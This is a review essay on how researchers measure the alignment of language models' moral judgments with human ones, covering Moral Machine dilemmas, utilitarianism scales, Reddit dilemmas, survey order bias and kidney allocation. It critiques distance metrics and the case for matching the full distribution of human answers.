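Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, changed how they reported their results after finding that some models answered as if tossing a coin. They used the Moral Machine's own code to generate 500 sessions of 13 dilemmas, and gave all 6,500 dilemmas to each model in the ten languages of the original website. They told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to type "1" or "2". They did not ask for the better or safer outcome, to avoid steering the answers.

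They then calculated two numbers for each model. One was the RMSE between the model's AMCEs and the human ones. The other was the mean absolute bias, the average size of the model's nine effects with their signs removed:

$$\text{MAB}=\frac19\sum_{j=1}^{9}|a_j|.$$

The measure of preference strength is zero when answers are chosen by coin toss. The table lists the seven models that gave enough valid answers, from smallest error to largest.

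| Model | Error (RMSE) | Mean absolute bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.299 | 0.15 |
| MPT 30B | 0.319 | 0.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.328 | 0.0 |
| MPT 7B | 0.336 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.367 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.394 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.672 | 0.26 |
| People | – | 0.27 |

MPT 30B, Falcon 7B and MPT 7B had the second, third and fourth smallest errors relative to the human averages, although they had practically no preferences. Vida and colleagues say that these low errors do not indicate a moral bias similar to people's, and they leave the three models out of the rest of their discussion.

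The paper attributes the low errors to the human results being "roughly uniformly distributed", which is hard to follow. A simpler explanation is that the error of a model with no preferences equals the root mean square of the human effects, which must be roughly 0.32 to 0.34 in these data. Multiplying by three, the square root of the number of effects, gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.0, a little below the baseline from the rounded global values. The nine human effects are also smaller here, with an average size of 0.27 compared with about 0.32 for the rounded values. A random baseline therefore has to be recalculated for each human reference.

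Even Gemini, the closest model to the human averages, had an error only about 6 to 11% lower than those of the models with no preferences. It favoured humans over pets and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, and had no significant preference on the other seven attributes. Vida and colleagues conclude that its moral bias does not match people's either.

Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 are real examples of the weakly reversed answerer. Both had slight preferences, including one for saving fewer people, and both had larger errors than the models with no preferences. Llama 3 70B shows why mean absolute bias can't replace the error. Its preferences were about as strong as people's, at 0.26 to 0.27, but it favoured pets over humans, smaller groups over larger ones and people of lower status over those of higher status. Its error of 0.672 is about the same as that of an answerer who reversed every human effect,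 which is twice the random baseline.

Vida and colleagues sort the models into groups with stark, little and no moral bias, but they don't give a numerical cut-off for having no preferences, and the line between the last two groups is not very clear. Llama 3 8B has a mean absolute bias of 0.06 with a 95% margin of 0.06, so its interval also reaches zero. MPT 7B's margin is 0.3, wide enough to include the human value. The margins on the errors are far smaller (0.003 to 0.005), so the wide intervals may come more from how the researchers combined uncertainties than from real doubt about MPT 7B.

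The three models with "no preference" based their answers on something other than the nine attributes. Vida and colleagues say that these models decide randomly, but they had set every model's temperature to zero, which makes a model give essentially the same reply each time it gets the same text. A model that always typed "1" would also appear to have no preference, because the researchers randomised which outcome came first.

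A model that refused on principle to consider gender, age, fitness or status would score zero on those four attributes, just like a model that hadn't understood the question, so an effect of zero isn't always a failure. In this study, failure seems the better explanation, since the three models also had trouble following the instructions. MPT 7B gave an invalid or blocked reply in 47% of its sessions, Falcon 7B in 33% and MPT 30B in 12%, while the figure was close to zero for Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. Valid replies don't prove that a model has preferences, though, because a model choosing at random between the options would also give valid replies.

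GPT-3.5's results also show how much can depend on the set-up. In Takemoto's 2023 study, its strongest preference was for saving more people. In the later comparison of 52 models, its distance was 0.7 to 0.9, well below the random baseline. Vida and colleagues, however, found that it leaned towards saving fewer people and that its error was above the baseline. They suspect that Takemoto's request to choose the case that was "better for autonomous driving" explains the difference, but they did not test this.

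### Ratings with the same average

Surveys that use rating scales have a similar weakness. On a seven-point agreement scale, three very different answerers can all have a mean of 4. One always answers 4 (standard deviation 0), another picks each of the seven numbers equally often (standard deviation 2), and a third answers 1 half the time and 7 the other half (standard deviation 3). If the human mean is 3.65, all three are 0.35 away from it.

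Measuring the error on each answer, instead of averaging the answers first, separates them. Let $X$ be a single answer from the model, $\mu$ the model's mean and $h$ the human mean. Splitting $X-h$ into $(X-\mu)+(\mu-h)$, squaring and averaging gives

$$E\big[(X-h)^2\big]=(\mu-h)^2+\text{Var}(X),$$

since the cross term averages to zero. The mean squared error is the squared difference of the means plus the variance of the model's answers. For the three answerers it is 0.12, 4.12 and 9.12. A comparison of averages keeps only the first term, and the Moral Machine distance is a comparison of averages too.

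However, the mean squared error increases with any spread in a model's answers, even spread that matches people's. Suppose that researchers compare each of the model's answers with the answer of a randomly chosen person, and that people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. A model that reproduced the human distribution perfectly would have a mean squared error of 2.88, twice the human variance. The model that always answers 4 would score 1.56. So this measure gives the random answerer a high error, but it also gives a perfect copy of the population a higher error than a model with no variation.

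### Withholding the averages of erratic models

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, dealt with the problem by not publishing some averages. Their benchmark adapts the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire. Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is whatever produces the most well-being for everyone. Five of the scale's nine statements are about impartial beneficence, which means helping strangers as much as those close to you, even if it leaves you worse off. One example is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could give it to effective causes. The other four are about instrumental harm, which means hurting some people to help a larger number. One example is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

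The 282 people in the human reference group gave mean ratings of 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm. The researchers gave the statements to fifteen models at a temperature of 0.5. They wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and repeated every prompt ten times, which produced 540 answers per model.

Most models endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than people do and rejected instrumental harm more firmly. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial" morality because it matches neither the public's views nor any established moral theory. Larger models endorsed beneficence less strongly, which brought their answers closer to people's.

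The published results give a mean for 25 of the 30 combinations of model and topic. For the other five, the researchers printed only the standard deviation, because they considered the mean uninformative when the answers varied so much. Falcon 40B has no mean for either topic, and its standard deviations are 2.76 for beneficence and 2.57 for harm. Falcon 7B, Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B have no mean for harm.

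The missing means appear in a second table in the paper, which compares the original statements with 90 new ones, and they show what the rule prevented. The last column of the table below combines the two gaps from the human means into a Euclidean distance. Standard deviations are in brackets, and an asterisk marks a mean that Marraffini and colleagues withheld from their main results.

| Answerer | Beneficence | Harm | Distance from people |
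|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 (1.20) | 3.31 (1.22) | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 (1.07) | 2.97 (1.68) | 0.62 |
| Falcon 40B | 4.27* (2.76) | 2.91* (2.57) | 0.74 |
| Uniform random answers | 4.00 (2.00) | 4.00 (2.00) | 0.77 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 (1.66) | 2.80* (2.28) | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 (0.96) | 2.04 (1.75) | 1.27 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 (1.65) | 1.65 (1.29) | 2.73 |

Falcon 40B would have come second out of fifteen, behind only Claude 3 Opus. Random answers would have come just after it, ahead of GPT-4 and the remaining models. On beneficence alone, random answers would have beaten every model except GPT-4. This is because people's averages lie near the middle of the scale, where random answers also average out.

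Marraffini and colleagues set their threshold by looking at a histogram of the variances, and they acknowledge that they did no statistical analysis to support it. They don't state the threshold, but their results place it between a standard deviation of 1.85, the largest with a published mean, and 2.28, the smallest without one. Uniform random answers would have a standard deviation of 2.0, so it's unclear whether the rule would catch them. The answers it did catch were more spread out than that. Falcon 40B's had a mean of 4.27 and a standard deviation of 2.76. The highest standard deviation possible with that mean on a seven-point scale is 2.99, so most of its answers must have been at or near the two ends.

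Such a spread need not mean that a model contradicts itself, because the 300 answers about beneficence cover five different statements. A model that always strongly agreed with three of them and always strongly disagreed with the other two would be consistent, but its standard deviation would be 2.94 and the rule would remove it. The results at a temperature of zero, which removes almost all the randomness, suggest that chance isn't the main cause of Falcon 40B's spread, since its standard deviations were still 2.88 and 2.21. The variation must come mostly from differences between the statements or between the six versions of the instructions. For example, a model that always chose the first option on the list would strongly disagree under one version and strongly agree under another.

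With the new statements, four of the five withheld means changed by less than half a point, while Falcon 7B's mean for harm rose from 3.89 to 4.69. The four stable means don't show that the models have stable preferences, because uniform random answers would average about 4 on any set of statements.

Large spreads can also distort the statistics researchers use to judge a gap. The paper's appendix gives effect sizes for all thirty combinations, including the withheld ones, as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation. The published values match what you get by dividing by the model's own standard deviation, so the same difference from people appears smaller when a model's answers vary more. On beneficence, Falcon 40B is 0.62 from the human mean and Gemini 1.5 Pro is 0.50, but their effect sizes are 0.22 and 0.38 (ignoring the sign), which makes Falcon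 40B look closer.

No limit on variance would exclude a model that answers 4 to everything, because its standard deviation is zero. Its distance from people is 0.77, the same as the random answerer's.

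## The case for matching the whole distribution of human answers

A model that gives the middle rating to every statement can come close to the human average, but it leaves out the disagreement behind that average. Some researchers argue that a model should also match the spread of human answers. If 70% of people think an act is acceptable and 30% think it is wrong, a model should give those two answers about 70% and 30% of the time.

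### Disagreement as part of the target

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the population it is meant to represent. For a question $x$, a population $G$ and every possible answer $y$, that means

$$P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\approx P_G(y\mid x).$$

Supporters of matching the whole distribution object to the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer on average. This treats differences between raters as noise, though a rater who prefers the less popular answer may have different values. They also object to comparing a model with a group's average answer, because both the model and the group have a whole distribution of answers.

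*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes studies that represent each demographic group by a single majority answer. People of the same age or nationality don't all believe the same things, so a model that always gives the majority answer misrepresents the group even when it identifies that answer correctly.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that a model matching the distribution of human answers should concentrate its own answers when people strongly agree. They also warn that a wide spread of answers can reflect either real human disagreement or just uncertainty that no human data support.

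Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge some problems with their proposal. A model that copies a population will express a harmful opinion as often as the population does. Somebody also has to choose the population, and it isn't obvious whom a general chatbot should represent. The proposal best suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, since the population is then known and the researcher wants to reproduce its distribution of answers.

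### Real dilemmas with many verdicts

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested how well models match divided opinion on everyday problems. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had declined to pay for a brother's graduate school. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept the 98.6% of replies that judged the poster plainly in the right or plainly in the wrong, and counted these as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Each reply also gives a reason.

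Models tend to side with whoever is telling the story. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models and people was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the poster, but over 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the poster. The models' training data also includes a great deal of Reddit, so they may have memorised the verdicts. To reduce both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each story neutrally. They then asked it three times whether the retelling looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never identified as one. On these stories, the divergence was 0.12 when commenters had supported the poster and 0.14 when they had condemned the poster. In a check with 100 people, participants were asked who was involved and what they had done, and 86 to 92% of those who read a rewritten story gave the most common answer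 among readers of the original.

This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 each. The researchers sorted the dilemmas by consensus, the share of commenters on the majority side, into five bands from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, with 323 or 324 dilemmas in each. Forum posts are unlikely to fall so evenly by chance, so the researchers probably balanced the bands, and an average over the whole dataset may not reflect the usual mix of posts on the forum.

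Ten models each gave as many verdicts on every dilemma as people had given, at a temperature of 1. The distance score is the absolute difference between the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and the share from the model. With two options, this equals the total variation distance.

Among single models, OpenAI's had the smallest average distances, at about 0.25, while the others ranged from 0.29 to 0.34. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't help. A "council", which took each answer from a randomly chosen model, did better than any single model, at 0.22.

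Models' answers were close to people's where people agreed, but the distance grew as consensus fell, reaching 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.31 for the council in the most divided band. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. According to the preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), that verdict was usually "acceptable". It's hard to tell whether this follows the forum's own leaning, because the preprint reports 63% of human verdicts as favourable and 27% as unfavourable, while the published version reverses the two figures.

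The breakdown by consensus is more informative than the overall averages. A model that answered by coin toss and one that always gave the majority verdict would both average a distance of 0.25 over the whole dataset, the same as OpenAI's models. But at the midpoint of the most divided band, the coin-toss model would miss the human share by 0.05 and the majority model by 0.45. At the midpoint of the most united band, those distances would be reversed. OpenAI's models miss by 0.34 in the most divided band, which is much nearer to the majority model's distance than to the coin-toss model's. This supports the researchers' conclusion that models fail to reproduce the division of opinion.

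### The values behind the verdicts

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons. A program extracted 3,783 different expressions of value from the explanations, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software grouped these into clusters, which five people tidied into 60 values. Four of the five arrived at the same final list.

Nine of the ten values that people appealed to most often were also in the models' top ten. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The entropy of the values mentioned, a measure of their variety scaled from 0 to 1, averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was widest on dilemmas where opinion was divided.

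Some of this difference may come from vocabulary, since 32 strangers will describe the same concern in more ways than one model asked 32 times. The choice of categories also involves judgment. The final list has separate entries for welfare and well-being, for instance, and merging or splitting such entries would change the percentages. Still, labelling alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 81.6% versus 35.2%.

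### Steering models with people's values

The researchers then tried to widen the range of the models' answers with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They counted how often people mention each of the 60 values, overall and within each topic. For each answer, they drew a random profile from the topic's distribution, typically three weighted values, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. A profile doesn't reveal how people judged the dilemma. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how closely each topic's distribution follows the overall one.

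Profiling reduced the average distance to 0.08, from 0.22 for the council. In the most divided band it fell from 0.31 to 0.05, and the share of mentions going to the models' top ten values dropped from 81.6% to 51.3%. On 300 new dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the distance fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

The specific values in the random profiles seem to matter, as well as the variety they add to the answers. Variety alone could explain the distance of 0.05 in the most divided band, because tossing a coin would do as well there. But over all the bands, tossing a coin would give an average distance of 0.25, three times the distance that profiling achieved. And when the researchers drew profiles in the same way from six broad moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty, the models came no closer to people than before.

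The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers tried five settings of $\alpha$ and reported the best. The other four gave distances of 0.12 to 0.18, still better than the council's. The reported 0.05 is also surprisingly small. With 32 answers per dilemma, a model whose underlying probability exactly matched an evenly split public would still miss by about 0.07 on average, by chance. Averaging the answers over several runs could explain the lower figure.

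### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, say that one model already captures human preferences as probabilities. They wrote 460 short English dilemmas, modelled on the Moral Machine, to test its six character attributes. They translated the dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented each one with its two options in both orders. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of the model's reply, an unfinished sentence ending in "it should save".

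For each attribute, they recorded the share of cases in which a model spared the side listed first in the table below. Their misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between a model's six shares and the six human shares, so it runs from 0 to $\sqrt6$, or about 2.45. They calculated it for each language and averaged the results, giving more weight to languages with more speakers.

The nineteen models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave the answers closest to people's, with a score of 0.55. GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o Mini came last at 1.45. Models did no worse in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.68 in Spanish.

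Jin and colleagues attribute the ranking to how the models divided their choices. GPT-4o Mini favoured one side nearly every time, for example sparing humans over pets in 100% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B had more moderate shares, and the researchers say it aligned well on most attributes by "capturing nuances probabilistically". The table compares Llama's average shares with those implied by the rounded global AMCEs.

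| Attribute | People | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80% | 87% |
| More over fewer | 80–85% | 80% |
| Young over elderly | 75% | 76% |
| Higher over lower status | 65% | 66% |
| Fit over less fit | 60% | 70% |
| Females over males | 55% | 85% |

Llama's percentages are close to the human ones, except on gender and perhaps fitness. But Jin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which leaves almost no randomness, so the 76% for age reflects Llama sparing the young in some dilemmas and languages and not in others, rather than about three times out of four in a given dilemma. The clearest example is the 87% for sparing humans over animals. When the researchers sorted the languages into four clusters by Llama's preferences, it always spared humans in three of them. The figure is below 100% because Llama gave more weight to animals in the fourth, which includes Georgian,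 Filipino and Tamil. A model that changes its answer with the language of the question isn't reproducing a division of opinion among people, even if its overall percentage is about right.

The scores also need careful interpretation, because with the human shares in the table, answering by coin toss would score about 0.54, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B. Always choosing the more popular side would score about 0.8, so favoring that side more consistently than people do can't explain GPT-4o Mini's 1.45. Either that model chose the less popular side on some attributes, or the researchers' human figures, which they matched to languages country by country, differ considerably from the global ones.

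### Firm disagreement and wavering

Suppose 100 people judge a dilemma and 70 call the act acceptable. Those 70 may firmly believe it is acceptable, and the other 30 may firmly believe it is wrong. Or all 100 may be torn, each with a 70% chance of saying "acceptable" on any given day. Surveying them once can't distinguish between these two cases.

Asking everyone again can. In the firm public, everybody repeats their first answer. In the wavering public, a person gives the same answer twice with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%. More generally, if person $i$ says "acceptable" with probability $\pi_i$ and the overall share is $p$, the variance of a randomly chosen answer has two parts:

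$$p(1-p)=\text{Var}(\pi_i)+E\big[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\big].$$

The variance of the $\pi_i$ measures disagreement between people, and the expected value of $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ measures wavering within each person. Their sum is 0.21 in both publics, but it comes entirely from disagreement in the firm public and entirely from wavering in the other.

A model sampled 100 times can also produce a 70/30 split, but all of that variance comes from one model giving different answers to the same question. It can perfectly match the distribution of a public divided between two firmly held views without holding either view.

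Real publics seem to be a mixture of people with different usual answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, which recruited 82 people, some pairs of patients came up twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. One pair split opinion 71.9% to 28.1%, close to the example's 70/30, but individuals chose their own usual patient 87.9% of the time.

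By a rough calculation from those figures and the published standard deviation, two answers from the same person would agree a little over 80% of the time, compared with 60% for answers from two different people. About three fifths of the variance comes from disagreement between people, and the rest from individuals changing their answers. A model that reproduced the 72/28 split by sampling would give the same answer twice only 60% of the time, making it much less consistent than the people it imitates.

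It isn't clear that a model should copy people's wavering. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a follow-up with 404 people, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to simplify how they decided as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow people who change their minds after reflection, but not people who are tired or distracted. A distribution of single answers mixes these cases together. The Moral Dilemma Dataset has the same limitation, since it records how commenters judged each story but not whether they would judge it the same way a week later.

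Profiling resembles a public with firm views more closely than plain sampling does, because each profile represents a person with particular priorities. One could test this by giving a model the same profile several times. If the verdict stayed the same, the spread in answers would come from differences between profiles, as it comes from differences between people in such a public.

Researchers can even match a distribution without changing the model. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a simple regression that converts a model's percentages into survey percentages, and tested it on questions they hadn't used to fit it. They scored the match from 0 to 100. For sampled answers, their five main models scored between 54 and 72 before the correction and between 83 and 85 after it. The correction is useful for estimating public opinion, but it adjusts the numbers after the model has answered, so the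 higher score isn't new evidence about the model's own preferences.

### Many users, one answer each

Defenders of distributional matching can reply that a widely used model resembles a public institution more than a single person. If a thousand people bring the same dilemma to a chatbot that matches the public, about 300 of them will hear a view that 30% of the public holds, whereas none will hear it from a chatbot that always gives the majority verdict. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Defenders can therefore accept that the model has no firm opinion, because they want it to represent other people's opinions.

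But a user who asks once gets one answer. Two people in the same situation could get opposite answers, and neither would learn that opinion was divided, since the range of answers appears only in the records of the company that runs the model.

A model that matches the public's overall distribution may still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still produces a 50/50 split overall, so its total variation distance is 0 from the public but 0.6 from each group.

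Sorensen and colleagues describe another kind of pluralism, which avoids the lottery by setting out all the reasonable views in a single answer. Russo and colleagues tested a version of this by merging several value profiles into one reply. A hundred people each compared merged replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. On a seven-point scale, they rated the merged replies higher for reflecting several perspectives (4.46 against 4.11), with no significant difference in usefulness or clarity. They preferred the merged reply in 51.6% of comparisons. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant (p = 0.032), which is hard to understand because a split at least that uneven would arise by chance nearly half the time in 500 comparisons.

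A model could also tell the user how people are divided. Kambhatla and colleagues found that models were better at this than at reproducing the division in their own answers. When the prompt gave no demographic details, the percentages that models stated scored 80 on average, compared with 64 for the distributions of their sampled answers. The researchers drew only five samples per question, so the sampled distributions are coarse.

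Neither solution would work for a self-driving car that has to hit one of two groups. To match a 70/30 split in human answers, the car would have to choose at random in each crash, with 70/30 odds. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control, though someone could defend it here as giving the minority's view its due weight.

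## Whether models answer too evenly or too decisively

A model can misrepresent a divided public by spreading its answers too evenly or by giving one answer too often. Which mistake produces the larger distance depends on how people are split, as it does on the Moral Dilemma Dataset. When people split 55/45, answering evenly gives a total variation distance of 0.05 and always giving the majority's answer gives 0.45, while at 95/5 the figures are reversed.

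More generally, when a share $p$ of people choose the more popular of two options, the distances are

$$\text{TV}_{\text{even}}=p-\tfrac12,\qquad \text{TV}_{\text{majority}}=1-p.$$

They are equal at $p=0.75$. When people are more divided than that, answering evenly is the cheaper mistake.

Critics of distance scores worry mainly about models with no preferences, whose evenly split answers can look human. Supporters of distributional matching worry mainly about models that give the same verdict nearly every time. Part of their disagreement is therefore over the factual question of which mistake models make.

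### Answers to a census

The most thorough evidence of even answers comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance, education, work and income, and the human reference is the 2019 answers of about 3.2 million people. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests.

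For each question, the researchers labeled the options A, B and so on. They took the probability the model gave each letter as its next word, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one.

The base models' answers hardly depended on the question. People split almost equally when asked their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past twelve months. Yet each model's answers had roughly the same entropy on both questions. Entropy varied much more between models and tended to be higher in larger ones.

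### The pull of the letter A

That pattern made the researchers suspect that the models were responding to the letters instead of the options. To check, they shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured how often each model chose A. For a question with $k$ options,

$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{A})-\frac1k.$$

A model that responds only to content scores 0, because each option appears under A equally often. A model that always chooses A scores 0.5 on a two-option question and 0.8 on a five-option one.

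Every model had a substantial bias toward option A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning didn't reduce it much. The researchers suspected that it arose because "A" often begins sentences in ordinary English. When they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models preferred I to A. Using less distinctive letters, such as R, S and N, somewhat weakened the preference for particular labels, but the models then relied more on an option's position in the list.

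This order bias can reverse a conclusion about whom a model represents. GPT-2 can appear to represent a population with far too many men or far too many women, depending on whether "male" or "female" comes first.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for the bias by averaging over different orders of the options, as survey researchers do with people. They used every possible order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more, but at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to its maximum on every question, regardless of model size.

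A model can give an even distribution after shuffling without being undecided. If it chooses A nine times in ten whatever the question, it answers "yes" 90% of the time when "yes" is option A and 10% of the time when "no" is option A. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, although each ordering on its own has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Many of the smaller base models probably reached their even averages partly in this way, while many of the larger ones were close to uniform before any shuffling. In both cases, the content of the question had little influence on the answer.

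### Closer to uniform than to people

After the adjustment, the instruction-tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question but generally stayed above that of the census. The researchers then calculated the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each model's answers to the census answers and to the uniform distribution. By this measure, every model was closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but it was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance from the census answers only in the largest models.

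The choice of measure may make this result look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose 98% of people answer "no" to a question and a model gives "no" a probability of 80%. By total variation, the model is closer to people (0.18) than to a uniform distribution (0.30). By the divergence the researchers used, it is closer to uniform (0.28 bits) than to people (0.43 bits), because this divergence heavily penalises a model for giving substantial probability to an answer few people choose. GPT-4's count of 6 might therefore be higher under another measure. But the measure can't fully explain the result, because on opinion surveys the researchers used the alignment scores of two earlier studies, one of them based on Wasserstein distance, and again found every model they tested closer to uniform than to any human group.

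### When the score describes the group

Some researchers compare a model with many demographic groups and conclude that it best represents the closest one. This method misleads if the model splits its answers evenly. For example, if a model answers by coin toss, and 60%, 40% and 90% of people in three groups call an act acceptable, the divergence from the model to the group is 0.03 bits for each of the first two groups and 0.74 bits for the third. The model appears to represent the first two groups equally well, although their majorities disagree, and to represent the third badly. These scores depend only on how evenly each group is divided, because the model's answers had nothing to do with any group's opinions.

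Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern with the populations of the 50 US states. Every model seemed better aligned with states whose answers had higher entropy. They then repeated the analysis for 60 demographic groups, using about 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey, and for about 60 national populations, using about 2,300 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research's Global Attitudes Surveys. Alignment again rose with the entropy of a group's answers. Three large instruction-tuned Llama models were exceptions on the American survey before the researchers shuffled the answer options. With shuffled options, the researchers report the pattern for all the models and surveys.

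This changes how one should read some earlier findings. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, held moderate political views, or were Protestant or Roman Catholic, and that the models represented widowed people and people over 65 poorly. The groups the models matched best also gave the most even answers among the survey's income, political and religious groups, while the over-65s and the widowed gave the least even answers among its age and marital groups. Choosing answers at random would therefore have produced the same ranking, so the ranking may not reflect who writes the text that models learn from.

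It is less certain how far this applies to moral preferences today. All 43 models date from 2024 or earlier. The census questions aren't moral, and a model has no sex, income or health insurance to report, so it's unclear what a faithful answer from it would be. The opinion surveys are more relevant because some of their questions concern values, but the researchers left OpenAI's models out of that part because of the cost, including GPT-4, whose census answers were the closest to people's.

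### Who gets the kidney

Studies of moral dilemmas more often find that models answer too decisively. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, summarises Takemoto's results as showing that models have almost deterministic preferences where people's are more graded. But the Moral Machine figures are averages over many different dilemmas, so a better test is to give a model the same dilemma repeatedly and count how often its answer changes.

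In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study with human participants and gave each model the full series 60 times at a temperature of 1.

People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Among the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B (two of the 840 answers each model gave) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Less popular" must mean less popular with that particular model, since Claude preferred patients with fewer dependents, against the human majority. If the human majority were the standard, consistently reversing even one of the 14 pairs would have raised Claude's share to at least 7%. The percentages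 therefore measure how much each model's answers varied, and a low figure doesn't imply agreement with people.

In another experiment, the models could express doubt by choosing to flip a coin. They seldom did, while people did so across the range of dilemmas. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

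The models also differed from people in which patients they chose. When one patient in a pair was better off on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and the models did too. With pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to be controversial, most models often settled on the patient that most people had not chosen. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to the time already spent waiting. A model that always picks the less popular side of a 60/40 split has a distance of 0.6, and making it less decisive would reduce the distance without changing its priorities.

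Training on human decisions helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. On new decisions by the same people, the accuracy of Qwen 3 14B rose from 58% to 77%. When the data included coin flips, the models began to choose them too, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient. The models also failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Comparing overall rates would not have revealed this mismatch, because a model can be undecided about as often as people are but over different dilemmas.

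### Ambiguous dilemmas and boundary mass

More recently, in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of their 302 dilemmas sets a moral rule against a reason for breaking it. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. They put each dilemma to each model 60 times, ten times for each combination of three wordings and two action orders, and recorded the share of answers in favor of breaking the rule.

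To measure how often a model is nearly undecided, they use what they call boundary mass. If $p_i$ is the share of rule-breaking answers to dilemma $i$, out of $N$ dilemmas, then

$$\text{BM}_\delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\,|p_i-0.5|\le\delta\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. With $\delta=0.2$, boundary mass is the share of dilemmas on which between 30% and 70% of the answers break the rule. It separates two models that a plain average would confuse. A model that answers 50/50 on every dilemma and a model that always breaks half the rules and always keeps the other half both average 50%, but the first has a boundary mass of 1 and the second has 0.

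When 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, their boundary mass was 0.6, meaning they were fairly evenly divided on 12 of the 20. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored at most 0.2, or four dilemmas out of 20. The human figure is approximate because each participant saw only one of four versions of each dilemma. With about 33 people per version, each share has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. Still, errors of that size are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 12 dilemmas and four.

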